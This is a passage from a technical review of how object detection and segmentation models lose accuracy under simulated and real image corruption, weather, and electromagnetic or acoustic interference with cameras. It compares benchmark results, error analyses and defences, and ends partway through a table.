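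Altındiş and colleagues also combined corruptions, applying one blur, one noise, one digital change and one weather effect to each image, all at the mildest severity. Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 fell from 37.1 to 8.6, keeping 23 percent of its score, which is less than it kept under any single corruption at severity 3. A car's camera may well face several such problems at once on a rainy night, so testing one corruption at a time can underestimate the loss in accuracy.

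By 2023, some segmentation models had become much larger and could handle objects outside a fixed list of classes. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these with more conventional models on COCO, using 17 changes at five severities. Two of the systems used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which draws a mask for whatever a point, box or phrase indicates. In these systems, a separate detector finds and names the objects and supplies a box for each, and SAM outlines what is inside. Their retention of 80 and 81 percent therefore reflects both the detector and SAM, because SAM can't outline objects that the detector misses.

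The conventional models did just as well when they had a good backbone. Mask2Former and MaskDINO have different heads, but both retained 68 percent with ResNet-50 and 81 percent with Swin-L. This repeats the 2019 pattern in newer models, although Swin-L also makes MaskDINO about four times as large. On ADE20K, a set of varied indoor and outdoor scenes they had not trained on, one of the SAM-based systems retained 73 percent and ODISE, which draws on an image generator, 79 percent.

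### The scores side by side

The table combines results from Michaelis et al., Altındiş et al., and Schiappa et al. Scores are mAP50:95 on a scale of 0 to 100, except those for PASCAL VOC, which are mAP50.

| Model | Type and output | Clean | Corrupted | Retention | Corruption set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | two-stage, boxes | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% | PASCAL-C |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | two-stage, boxes | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | COCO-C |
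| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | one-stage, boxes | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50% | COCO-C |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 | multi-stage, boxes | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% | COCO-C |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | two-stage, masks | 34.2 | 16.8 | 49% | COCO-C |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | two-stage, boxes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% | Cityscapes-C |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | two-stage, masks | 32.7 | 10.0 | 31% | Cityscapes-C |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | two-stage, masks | 37.1 | 20.9 | 56% | Altındiş, severity 3 |
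| SOLOv2, ResNet-50 | one-stage, masks | 37.5 | 22.2 | 59% | Altındiş, severity 3 |
| YOLACT++, ResNet-50 | one-stage, masks | 33.7 | 24.7 | 73% | Altındiş, severity 3 |
| Mask R-CNN, SpineNet-96 | two-stage, masks | 41.2 | 28.7 | 70% | Altındiş, severity 3 |
| Mask R-CNN, MViTv2-T | two-stage, masks | 43.8 | 31.2 | 71% | Altındiş, severity 3 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | transformer, masks | about 44 | about 30 | 68% | Schiappa, 17 changes |
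| Mask2Former, Swin-L | transformer, masks | about 47 | about 38 | 81% | Schiappa, 17 changes |
| SAM with a FocalDINO detector | detector plus SAM, masks | about 42 | about 34 | 81% | Schiappa, 17 changes |
| Painter | generalist transformer, masks | about 28 | about 23 | 82% | Schiappa, 17 changes |

The approximate scores come from two ratios that Schiappa and colleagues publish. One gives the average loss in points and the other gives that loss as a share of the clean score, so dividing the first by the second recovers the clean score. Rounding makes the results uncertain by up to about four points.

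Retention can be compared only between rows with the same corruption set. Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 retained 49 percent on COCO-C and 56 percent in Altındiş and colleagues' tests. The second model had trained for longer, but the corruptions also differed. Leaving out the two mildest of Altındiş and colleagues' corruptions, brightness and saturation, would lower its retention from 56 to 51 percent. Schiappa and colleagues' set is also gentler because it includes rotating, shifting and shearing the picture, with the annotations adjusted to match, which moves objects but leaves them visible. The 81 percent for SAM is therefore not evidence that segmentation became much more robust between 2019 and 2023.

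Of all the models that Schiappa and colleagues tested on COCO masks, Painter had the highest retention but the lowest accuracy. Retention alone would hide that low accuracy, so the corrupted score belongs in the table.

### Noise, blur, weather and compression

Differences between corruptions are larger than most differences between models, but an average over corruptions hides them. The next table gives retention for three of Altındiş and colleagues' Mask R-CNN models. The last column gives Becker and colleagues' measurements, in decibels, of the same kinds of corruption on COCO images, also at severity 3. Fewer decibels mean a greater change to the pixels.

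| Simulated corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, group normalisation | MViTv2-T | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 36% | 42% | 51% | 20.2 dB |
| Defocus | 42% | 40% | 55% | 22.2 dB |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 48% | 62% | 15.2 dB |
| Gaussian noise | 43% | 51% | 60% | 15.8 dB |
| JPEG compression | 48% | 59% | 66% | 26.7 dB |
| Snow | 46% | 53% | 66% | 11.2 dB |
| Frost on the lens | 51% | 56% | 69% | 9.7 dB |
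| Spatter on the lens | 68% | 72% | 82% | 22.5 dB |
| Fog | 78% | 85% | 90% | 12.3 dB |
| Lower contrast | 65% | 89% | 85% | 14.4 dB |
| Changed brightness | 89% | 91% | 94% | 12.9 dB |

Noise and blur did the most harm. The ResNet-50 model lost half of its accuracy under compression, even though compression changed the pixels least, and about a tenth under a large change in brightness. The same model kept 78 percent of its accuracy in simulated fog but 46 percent in simulated snow, because the streaks of snow break up local structure that fog preserves. A benchmark's weather score therefore depends on how much fog and snow it contains.

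Group normalisation helped a lot with contrast and not at all with defocus, as expected from how it works. The better backbone helped with every corruption. Among the corruptions that cut ResNet-50's accuracy by about half or more, MViTv2-T gained most under impulse noise and least under the two kinds of blur. In Michaelis and colleagues' tests, blur was also the exception to the fixed loss of points. A plausible reason is that blur removes fine detail, while noise leaves much of it in the image for a good network to pick out.

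Schiappa and colleagues also found that blur and compression were the hardest corruptions for all the models they tested. In one example, light JPEG compression made ODISE label a person partly as a handbag, although the mask was correct. At higher severities, the mask got worse too.

### Small and large objects

Detectors and segmenters should lose a larger share of their accuracy on small objects, for the geometric reasons given earlier, but the large benchmarks provide only indirect evidence of this. The low retention on Cityscapes is consistent with it, though Cityscapes differs from COCO in much more than object size.

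*DETECBENCH* found that detectors that scored well on large objects usually scored well on small and medium ones too, both on clean images and in simulated fog and low light. This correlation doesn't show how much accuracy detectors lose at each object size. It would be just as strong if every detector lost 30 percent of its accuracy on large objects and 60 percent on small ones.

Schiappa and colleagues' results by object type are somewhat more informative. Their convolutional models retained the least accuracy on kitchen items (58 percent), indoor items such as books and toothbrushes (61 percent), accessories (62 percent) and sports equipment (63 percent), and the most on people (74 percent). The first four groups contain many small objects, but they also differ from people in shape, texture and number of training examples, and Schiappa and colleagues doubt that size explains every pattern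 they saw. Their large multimodal models had an advantage both on sports equipment, which is mostly small, and on outdoor objects such as benches, which are mostly larger.

### Simulated corruption and real bad weather

Real weather changes the scene as well as the image. Snow covers parked cars, and people carry umbrellas in the rain, so a loss of accuracy in bad weather is not entirely due to degraded images. The severity of the weather is also hard to determine. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. It retained 85 percent of its clear-weather accuracy in snow and 99 percent in rain, but many of the "rainy" images show a wet road and no falling rain. A second model, trained on daytime images, retained 72 percent of its daytime accuracy at night.

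BDD100K's validation set had only 13 foggy images, too few to test on, so Michaelis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds realistic simulated fog to street scenes. Contrast in this fog fades with distance d as e^(−βd), where β is the attenuation coefficient. Retention was 83 percent in the thinnest fog, where contrast falls to 5 percent at about 600 metres, and 51 percent in the thickest, where it falls to that level at about 150 metres.

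The semantic segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests the link more directly. It scores models trained on Cityscapes on both simulated corruptions at severity 3 and ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The models' average scores on the simulated images correlated very strongly with their scores on ACDC. The paper concludes that simulated corruption is a reliable enough substitute that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather.

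That goes further than the evidence. A correlation across models shows that the simulated test ranks them in roughly the right order, not that the losses are the same size. If two models scored 80 and 60 on clean images, 40 and 30 on simulated corruption, and 60 and 45 in real weather, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulated losses would be twice the real ones. Better models also tend to score higher on everything, so clean accuracy alone could produce much of the correlation. Comparing retention on the simulated and real images would be a stricter test.

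Scores under simulated snow correlated strongly with scores on ACDC, while scores under simulated fog and brightness correlated only weakly. Because the ACDC score covers all four conditions together, these correlations don't show whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. The benchmark also included no tests of detectors on real weather.

There is other evidence that simulated and real damage differ. In their paper on self-aware detection, Becker and colleagues built a monitor that uses a detector's backbone features to detect whether an image is damaged. Its score is 50 if it does no better than guessing and 100 if it separates clean and damaged images perfectly. With YOLOv10, it scored 89 on the mildest simulated corruptions of COCO and 97 on the strongest. On real photographs from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, it scored 69 for heavy snow, 77 for dense fog and 79 for heavy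 rain. The change of dataset is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the monitor scored at least 82 on simulated corruptions of five other datasets. Adding simulated weather to its training raised the scores for real snow, fog and rain to 72, 82 and 87, so simulated weather evidently resembles real weather to some degree. These scores don't measure the detector's accuracy, though, and an image can look unusual without making objects harder to detect.

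Michaelis and colleagues tested their repainted training pictures against both simulated and real damage. On Cityscapes-C, training with these pictures recovered 5.0 of the 24.2 points lost to corruption, or 21 percent. In the thickest simulated fog, it recovered 42 percent of the loss. On real images from BDD100K, it recovered 0.6 of the 4.2 points lost in snow (14 percent) and 1.0 of the 8.5 points lost at night (12 percent).

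## Experiments with real cameras under interference

Experiments with real cameras confirm that interference makes detectors miss objects and report objects that are not there. They are weaker evidence on whether detection is more fragile than classification, because none of them ran the same test on an image classifier.

Real captures contain noise from the interference and colours that depend on how the camera reacts, while a simulation contains only the damage its programmer chose to include. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gave the first explanation of how lost rows produce colour strips. When the researchers reproduced real strips in software, the colours sometimes differed because the camera kept adjusting its exposure and light sensitivity, and the detector was sensitive to the difference. They also recorded damage that the simulated strips described earlier mostly leave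 out. If many rows are lost at once, part of the next frame fills the gap, and the picture combines two moments. In their examples, this stitching cut the number of people a face detector found from seven to one in one scene and raised it from two to twelve in another.

Real captures are slow to collect. In their simulation paper, Zhang and colleagues needed 96 seconds on average to capture each damaged photograph, compared with half a second to simulate one. Most of the datasets below therefore contain no more than about 100 scenes. Many also consist of replayed images, which the camera photographed from a screen. Replaying keeps the scene identical in the clean and damaged captures, but a screen is flat and has its own pixel grid and brightness.

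*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports the same strong correlation as *SEMSEGBENCH* between simulated corruption and real bad weather, and a stronger one for the worst simulated corruption. Both results come from semantic segmentation, so they don't show whether simulated lost rows can replace real ones when testing detectors.

### Colour strips on a real road

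Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, photographed traffic from a bridge over a road. They collected 94 pairs of pictures, each pair taken in quick succession, with interference in only one of the two. For comparison, they used 85 pairs of replayed driving scenes from *GlitchHiker*. At least three people annotated the persons, cars, trucks and buses in each dataset, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

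The experiments used three detectors trained on COCO. Each was tested, fine-tuned on the clean images, and tested again. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | Training | Road, clean to damaged | Relative drop | Replayed, clean to damaged | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO only | 16.0 to 10.9 | 32% | 25.4 to 16.0 | 37% |
| | fine-tuned | 67.6 to 50.5 | 25% | 69.9 to 42.8 | 39% |
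| YOLOv8 | COCO only | 26.9 to 21.0 | 22% | 28.5 to 26.8 | 6% |
| | fine-tuned | 68.0 to 31.1 | 54% | 81.9 to 37.3 | 54% |
| Co-DETR | COCO only | 31.6 to 26.8 | 15% | 32.4 to 31.8 | 2% |
| | fine-tuned | 90.3 to 88.4 | 2% | 89.1 to 87.7 | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Co-DETR was so robust because it is a transformer. That can't be the whole explanation, since the original DETR is also a transformer and lost 51 percent in their simulation. The backbone may matter more, as it did for Co-DETR in *DETECBENCH*.

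### Hidden people and false trucks

The street study also counted the objects that detectors missed and the ones they falsely detected because of interference. These are the counts for the fine-tuned detectors on the 94 damaged road images.

| Detector | Hidden persons | Hidden cars | Hidden trucks | Hidden buses | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
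| YOLOv8 | 38 | 39 | 14 | 1 | 38 |
| Co-DETR | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The strips kept Faster R-CNN's first stage from proposing any region around several of the annotated objects, so its second stage could not label them. Persons and cars were affected most, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their small size as seen from the bridge. Before fine-tuning, the detector missed 78 cars and 35 persons because of the interference.

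Faster R-CNN misses objects when its proposals fail, but this doesn't make two-stage detectors especially likely to miss objects. YOLOv8, which has no proposal stage, missed more objects than Faster R-CNN on the road images, both before fine-tuning (149 against 123) and after (92 against 35).

Of the 38 nonexistent objects that the fine-tuned YOLOv8 detected, 34 were trucks. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a false truck detection and found large areas of false colour. They attribute these errors to YOLOv8's single-pass design combined with overfitting during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was probably the main cause, because YOLOv8 detected only 12 nonexistent trucks on the road images before fine-tuning, and none on the replayed scenes after being fine-tuned on them.

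These counts depend on human judgement, because the researchers removed by hand every error they did not attribute to the interference. Some filtering is reasonable, since a detector also makes mistakes on clean images. But a fixed rule, such as subtracting every error that also occurs on the matching clean image, would have been easier to check.

### Testing on familiar scenes

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on the clean counterparts of the damaged test images and describe no separate clean test set. The fine-tuned detectors' score of 90.3 on clean images may therefore come partly from memorising the scenes.

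This overlap could bias the results in either direction. A detector that has memorised a scene might report a car in the right place even when a strip obscures it, and so look more robust than it is, while one that depends on the exact colours of its training images would look more fragile. YOLOv8 fits the second description. Fine-tuning raised its score by 41 points on clean road images but only 10 points on damaged ones, so its relative drop from clean to damaged images grew from 22 to 54 percent.

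Fine-tuning on clean images can reduce robustness even without this overlap. In their simulation paper, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors on 700 clean COCO images and tested them on 300 others with simulated strips. YOLOX's mAP50 fell from 0.52 to 0.46 and DETR's from 0.25 to 0.21, but Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.29 to 0.32.

After fine-tuning, interference caused at least one error in 56 of the 94 road images for YOLOv8 and in 5 for Co-DETR. If the images were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 50 to 69 percent and 2 to 12 percent, so chance would not explain the difference, even with so few images. However, all 94 images show the same road from the same angle, so more images from that bridge would not show whether the result holds elsewhere.

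### Rankings that change with the experiment

A later experiment produced yet another ranking. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that interference can also cover a picture with semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue. No rows are lost, so objects stay in place and a shift can't explain the loss of accuracy. The researchers tested six detectors on 93 replayed street scenes.

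The next table compares relative drops across the experiments. Those with simulated strips and rainbow bands use mAP50, while the street study averages over several overlap thresholds.

| Experiment | R-CNN family | YOLO family | DETR family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated strips | 51% (Mask R-CNN) | 19% | 51% |
| Real strips on the road, COCO training only | 32% | 22% | 15% |
| Real strips on the road, fine-tuned | 25% | 54% | 2% |
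| Rainbow bands | 5% | 14–18% | 9% |

YOLOv8 was among the least affected detectors in simulation and the most affected after fine-tuning on the road images. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy loss on the road images was close to its loss in simulation, so real interference alone did not reverse its rank. The rainbow comparison also mixes design with size, because its YOLO models were the smallest versions available while its Faster R-CNN had a large ResNeXt-101 backbone. These experiments therefore don't support a general claim that one family of detectors is safer than another.

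The rainbow results fit the prediction that strict overlap thresholds increase the loss. All six detectors lost a larger share of mAP50:95 than of mAP50. YOLOv8 lost 23 percent of its mAP50:95 and 14 percent of its mAP50, while Faster R-CNN lost 11 and 5 percent. Looser boxes would produce this pattern, but YOLOv8 also missed many more objects. Its recall fell from 0.75 to 0.56, while its precision rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

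### Success rates in *GlitchHiker*

*GlitchHiker* used a different measure, the attack success rate. Jiang and colleagues replayed 100 driving photographs to three cameras and used interference to add one colour strip of varying position and width to each image. They counted an attack as successful if it hid, created or relabelled at least one object in the detector's output.

Success rates ranged from 81.0 to 99.3 percent, depending on the camera and the detector. Faster R-CNN had the highest average, at 98.5 percent, and YOLOv3 the lowest, at 82.7 percent. Across all four detectors, strips hid an object in 77.2 percent of attacks, created one in 60.0 percent and relabelled one in 27.8 percent.

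A second test, on images of people, gave attack success rates from 69.8 to 84.0 percent. It tested face detection, although Zhang and colleagues list it as face recognition in their simulation paper. An attack succeeded if the number of detected faces changed, and the models did not have to identify anyone, so the test can't be used to compare locating with identifying. The lower rates also don't show that faces are easier than cars to detect under interference, because a face can't be relabelled as another class, and if one face disappears while a false one appears, the number stays the same and the attack counts as a failure.

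In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues conclude that strips affect finding faces more than recognising them. This agrees with the claim that locating is the more fragile step, but they give no success rates for recognition to support their conclusion.

### Blur caused by sound

Sound can also corrupt an image by interfering with a camera's image stabilisation. In many cameras, motion sensors measure how the camera is moving, and the stabilisation shifts the lens or the picture to compensate. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Poltergeist* that sound can make these sensors register movement that is not happening. The camera then compensates for the false movement, which blurs the picture.

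They first studied the effect with simulated blur. In one image, slight blur lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a car from 0.997 to 0.919, and medium blur made the detector miss the car. In another, slight blur made it detect a person, with a confidence of 0.902, where it had found nothing before. Under other blurs, it labeled a car as a bus with a confidence of 0.99 or as a person with a confidence of 0.969. Confident false detections like these lower average precision the most.

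In a larger simulation, software searched for the blur most likely to achieve a chosen result. It hid every object it targeted, for all five detectors and in both driving datasets. This success rate is a worst case, found by trying many blurs, and does not measure how much accuracy a detector loses under ordinary camera shake.

Ji and colleagues then tested real blur with a phone camera in a moving car. They recorded 12 five-second videos at four kinds of location and ran Faster R-CNN on the 1,800 frames. On average, the attacks hid the chosen object in 98.3 percent of frames, created a chosen object in 43.7 percent and changed one chosen label into another in 43.1 percent.

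The real attacks targeted a specific class, for example by creating a truck, so they should be compared with simulated attacks that did the same. For the classes used in the four creation videos, simulated attacks on Faster R-CNN with BDD100K images succeeded 34 percent of the time on average. Real blur was therefore at least roughly as effective as simulated blur. However, the average for real attacks is very uncertain, because the success rate for creating an object ranged from 17.1 percent in one video to 75.7 percent in another, and neighbouring video frames are almost identical. Ji and colleagues did not test the built-in cameras of self-driving cars.

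Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a follow-up, *Giving AI a Headache*. They replayed 100 COCO images to a camera without image stabilisation while shaking it with sound. At the most damaging pitches, the detection rate of YOLO11 fell by nearly 10 percent and its average confidence by over 7 percent. At most other pitches, confidence hardly changed. The detector missed bowls and a cup, mistook a traffic light for a person and reported a person on an empty stretch of road.

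Their detection rate is the share of the detector's predictions with a confidence of at least 0.5, not the share of real objects found. If YOLO11 stops reporting an object, that object drops out of the calculation. Suppose it makes eight confident predictions and two weak ones. If blur removes four confident predictions and one weak one, the rate remains 80 percent even though half of the predictions are gone. The 10 percent figure may therefore understate the damage.

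### Why success rates and mAP drops don't share a scale

A success rate counts the images in which interference hides at least one object, while recall and mAP depend on how many objects the detector still finds. Suppose ten images contain ten objects each, and interference hides ten objects in total. The success rate is 100 percent if it hides one object in every image, but only 10 percent if it hides all ten in the same image. Recall falls by a tenth in both cases.

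Success rates also rise with the number of objects per image. If each of n objects has an independent chance p of disappearing, the chance that at least one disappears is

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 10 percent, this probability is 41 percent for five objects and 88 percent for twenty. A detector that finds more objects in clean images can therefore lose more of them, which can make it look more fragile.

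This may have affected the rankings in *GlitchHiker*. On 200 BDD100K images in *Poltergeist*, YOLOv3 detected 3.7 relevant objects per image and YOLOv5 detected 8.5. The *GlitchHiker* photographs came from the same dataset. If they were similar, the formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that a strip hides any one object.

| Detector | Images with a hidden object | Objects found per image | Estimated chance per object |
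|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 69.4% | 3.7 | 27% |
| YOLOv4 | 69.4% | 7.7 | 14% |
| YOLOv5 | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.5% | 5.6 | 35% |

YOLOv5 looks more fragile than YOLOv3 when measured per image but less fragile when measured per object. The estimates assume that objects disappear independently, which is only roughly true when one strip can cover several objects.

mAP compares predictions with human annotations, whereas *GlitchHiker* measures attack success by comparing the detector's output before and after the attack. If a strip removes a false detection, mAP can rise, but the attack still counts as a success. If a box moves so far that its IoU with the earlier box falls to 0.5 or below, the shift counts as one hidden object and one created object.

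The street study reported both measures, and they give very different results. On the replayed images, the success rate against YOLOv8 without fine-tuning was 86.7 percent, but the mAP drop was only 6 percent. On the road images, fine-tuning made YOLOv8 more robust by success rate, which fell from 85.2 to 59.6 percent, but less robust by mAP drop, which rose from 22 to 54 percent. The success rates before fine-tuning need some caution, because several of them, including both given here, do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 94 or 85, so some images may have been left out.

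### Spotting corrupted frames

*SoK* (2026), an overview of research on electromagnetic interference attacks, recommends that researchers spend less effort finding vulnerable devices case by case and more on theory and defence. One defence is to identify corrupted frames before a detector's output affects a decision.

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, and the camera uses these pixels to calibrate black. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used them to detect interference, because their values should hardly change with the scene. The standard deviation of the covered pixels in a frame averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it.

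Flagging every frame whose standard deviation exceeded a threshold worked well on all four sensors tested. A randomly chosen damaged frame had a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen clean one 98.0 to 99.6 percent of the time. With the threshold set so that missed frames and false alarms were equally common, the error rate was between 0.9 and 4.2 percent.

For the sensor with an error rate of 2.7 percent, Zhang and colleagues calculate the chance of missing an attack in 30 consecutive frames as 0.027³⁰, which is practically zero. This assumes the misses are independent, but interference too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame would probably be too weak in the next, so the true chance could be far higher. A false alarm rate of 2.7 percent is also a practical problem, because at 30 frames per second it means a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest a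 majority vote over several frames, which would remove isolated false alarms.

Camera makers rarely give users access to the sensor's covered pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels to imitate them. The method should not detect fog, a dirty lens or blur caused by sound, because these change only the light that reaches the sensor.

Ordinary pixels could reveal more kinds of damage, but their values also change with lighting, texture and movement. Jiang and colleagues compared colours between images and found an average difference of 1.12 in one group of clean images, and as much as 3.97 in images with strips. A passing red lorry might also cause a large difference. In the 2026 study, a neural network that examined ordinary pixels made no errors, but it was trained and tested on slices of the same 90 images. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a network would need much more varied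 data to work reliably elsewhere.

Once a system has found the damage in a frame, it can discard the damaged part. According to Zhang and colleagues, one such method, by Kang and colleagues, preserves at least about 80 percent of a model's original performance. Kang and colleagues tested it on image classification, where the rest of the picture is often enough to support the right label. A detector, however, would lose any object that lies entirely within the discarded part.

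## Which errors grow, and how a bad box spoils a mask

Corruption can lower a detector's AP in several ways, as Altındiş and colleagues show with one COCO street scene. Simulated blur made Mask R-CNN miss the traffic lights and most of the people, impulse noise made it label a pole as a tie, and snow and frost made it detect the same bus more than once. JPEG compression made it miss the people on the bus and detect a nonexistent person on top of the bus.

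It matters which of these errors grow, because poor recognition alone can cause a missed object or a wrong label, while a loose box or a ragged outline suggests a problem with the extra work that detection and segmentation add.

### Repairing one kind of error at a time

Bolya and colleagues built TIDE to separate these errors. The software sorts a detector's errors into six types, then corrects all the errors of one type at a time and recomputes AP. The rise in AP measures how much that type of error lowers accuracy. The definitions below use the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 and a lower one of 0.1.

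| Error | Definition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | correct the label |
| Loose box | right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | replace the box with the annotated one |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | delete the prediction |
| Duplicate | right class and a good box, but a higher-scoring prediction already matches the object | delete the prediction |
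| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | delete the prediction |
| Missed object | an undetected object that no wrong label or loose box accounts for | remove the object from the total to be found |

The last repair removes the object because adding a prediction would mean inventing a confidence score for it.

In the three-car example, the clean image had an AP of 0.917, and its only error was a duplicate detection. Blur then lowered the IoU of the second car's box from 0.62 to 0.45, and AP fell to 0.5.

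| Repair | AP gained on the clean image | AP gained on the blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loose box | none to repair | 0.417 |

TIDE starts each repair from the original predictions, whereas COCO's own analysis tool repairs errors cumulatively. The cumulative weights add up to the whole loss but depend on the order of repair. On the blurred image, the duplicate has a weight of 0.056 if it is repaired first and 0.083 if it is repaired after the loose box. When Bolya and colleagues repaired background errors before label errors in Mask R-CNN's COCO results, the apparent weight of the background errors fell greatly.

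Even with TIDE, an error type can seem to shrink under corruption when the number of such errors has not changed. In the example, the duplicate is the same prediction in the clean and corrupted images, but its weight fell by a third because the detector found fewer cars in the corrupted one.

*Differences in Detection* (2026) matches two models' predictions object by object and labels the unmatched predictions with TIDE's error types. An experimenter could apply the same matching to one detector's predictions on clean and corrupted copies of an image to see which individual errors the corruption added.

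*From Spatial to Spectral* (2026) gives indirect evidence about blur. It applied TIDE to detectors of small objects in undamaged images and found that versions which preserved more fine detail missed fewer objects and produced fewer loose boxes. Since blur removes fine detail, it should increase both errors. The paper claims that preserving detail caused the improvement, but its modified detectors may also differ from the originals in other ways.

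### The classifier behind many loose boxes

A detector can output a loose box even when the part of the network that draws boxes has not failed. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined why Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet missed objects. For each missed object, they checked whether any proposal covered it with an IoU of at least 0.5, whether the box was still good after the network adjusted it, and what scores the classifier gave to the good boxes. RetinaNet has no separate proposal stage, so they used its dense grid of starting boxes instead.

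The table gives each fault's share of the missed objects. ExDark is a collection of photographs taken in low light.

| Fault | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| The adjustment spoiled a good box | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| The classifier scored the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
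| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Duplicate removal deleted the better box | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

Miller and colleagues attribute the last fault to the classifier too, because duplicate removal relies on the best box having the highest score. By their count, the classifier is responsible for 77.5 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO and 94 percent of RetinaNet's.

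TIDE classed about 40 percent of the same misses as localisation errors, either alone or combined with a wrong label. Miller and colleagues found that the classifier caused most of these. In RetinaNet, proposals and box adjustments caused 6.0 percent of all misses, while localisation errors made up 39.5 percent, so the classifier must have caused at least about 85 percent of the localisation errors.

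Blur could produce such an error without moving any box. In a hypothetical example, a car is 100 pixels wide, and the network has drawn two boxes of the right size around it. Box A is 10 pixels too far right and has an IoU of 0.82 with the car. Box B is 36 pixels too far right and has an IoU of 0.47 with the car. The boxes have an IoU of 0.59 with each other, so duplicate removal keeps only the one with the higher score.

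| | Score of box A | Score of box B | Box kept | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.80 | 0.70 | A | correct |
| Blurred image | 0.60 | 0.65 | B | loose box, and the car counts as undetected |

But deleting the better box was only a small part of the problem. More often, although the output looks the same, the classifier scored every well-placed box as background or another class, and a badly placed box with the right label survived.

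These results have two limits. Miller and colleagues ignored predictions with confidence below 0.3, but AP usually includes many of them, so some objects they counted as missed would be low-ranked detections under AP. They also treated the backbone as an input to the other parts rather than as a possible source of error, so if poor features make a car look like background, they attribute the error to the classifier.

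None of the datasets pairs clean images with corrupted versions of the same scenes, so the study doesn't show which faults corruption adds. The low-light photographs in ExDark had about the same miss rate as COCO, with fewer proposal failures and more confusion between classes. But ExDark has only 12 classes and different scenes, so darkness may not be the reason for these differences. In images from robots exploring underground, 83 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95 percent of RetinaNet's occurred because the classifier mistook objects for background. In images of objects that a person rotated in front of a robot, the main fault was confusion between classes. The main fault evidently depends on the kind of difficulty, and it was rarely box adjustment.

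### Loose and strict thresholds under colour strips

If corruption mainly shifts boxes, accuracy should fall much more at an IoU threshold of 0.75 than at 0.5. The next table compares the losses that Zhang and colleagues measured under simulated colour strips with those from Borji's 2022 experiment, which moved Mask R-CNN's boxes by two pixels and changed nothing else.

| Disturbance | Loss of mAP50 | Loss of mAP75 |
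|---|---|---|
| Boxes moved by two pixels | 7% | 25% |
| Strips, DETR | 50% | 52% |
| Strips, Faster R-CNN | 47% | 54% |
| Strips, YOLOX | 17% | 22% |

Moving the boxes reduced accuracy more than three times as much at the strict threshold as at the loose one, while the strips reduced it at most 1.3 times as much. Slightly misplaced boxes therefore can't explain most of the loss.

The ratio of mAP75 to mAP50 gives a rough idea of how tight the remaining boxes are. For Faster R-CNN, it fell from 0.71 on clean images to 0.62 with strips, so the remaining boxes became looser. For YOLOX, it fell from 0.75 to 0.71, barely more than rounding could produce. DETR lost half of its accuracy, but its ratio hardly changed. If any annotated boxes were not corrected for the lost rows, they would have increased the loss at the strict threshold, so the true effect on box quality may be even smaller.

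A large loss in mAP50 can come from missed objects, but also from wrong labels, confident false detections, changes in ranking, or boxes that are off by more than a third of the object's width. Rescoring the same predictions at an IoU threshold of 0.1 would help separate badly placed boxes from missed objects, because it would accept most of those boxes while the missed objects would still count as missed.

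### What training on strips recovered

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could learn to cope with the strips. They fine-tuned one copy of each detector on 700 clean COCO images and another on the same images with simulated strips, both for 150 epochs (passes through the training set). The clean-tuned copies are needed as a control because any extra training can change a detector's accuracy.

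| Detector | Score | Clean images, no tuning | Strips, no tuning | Strips, tuned on clean images | Strips, tuned on strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | mAP50 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| | mAP75 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| YOLOX | mAP50 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
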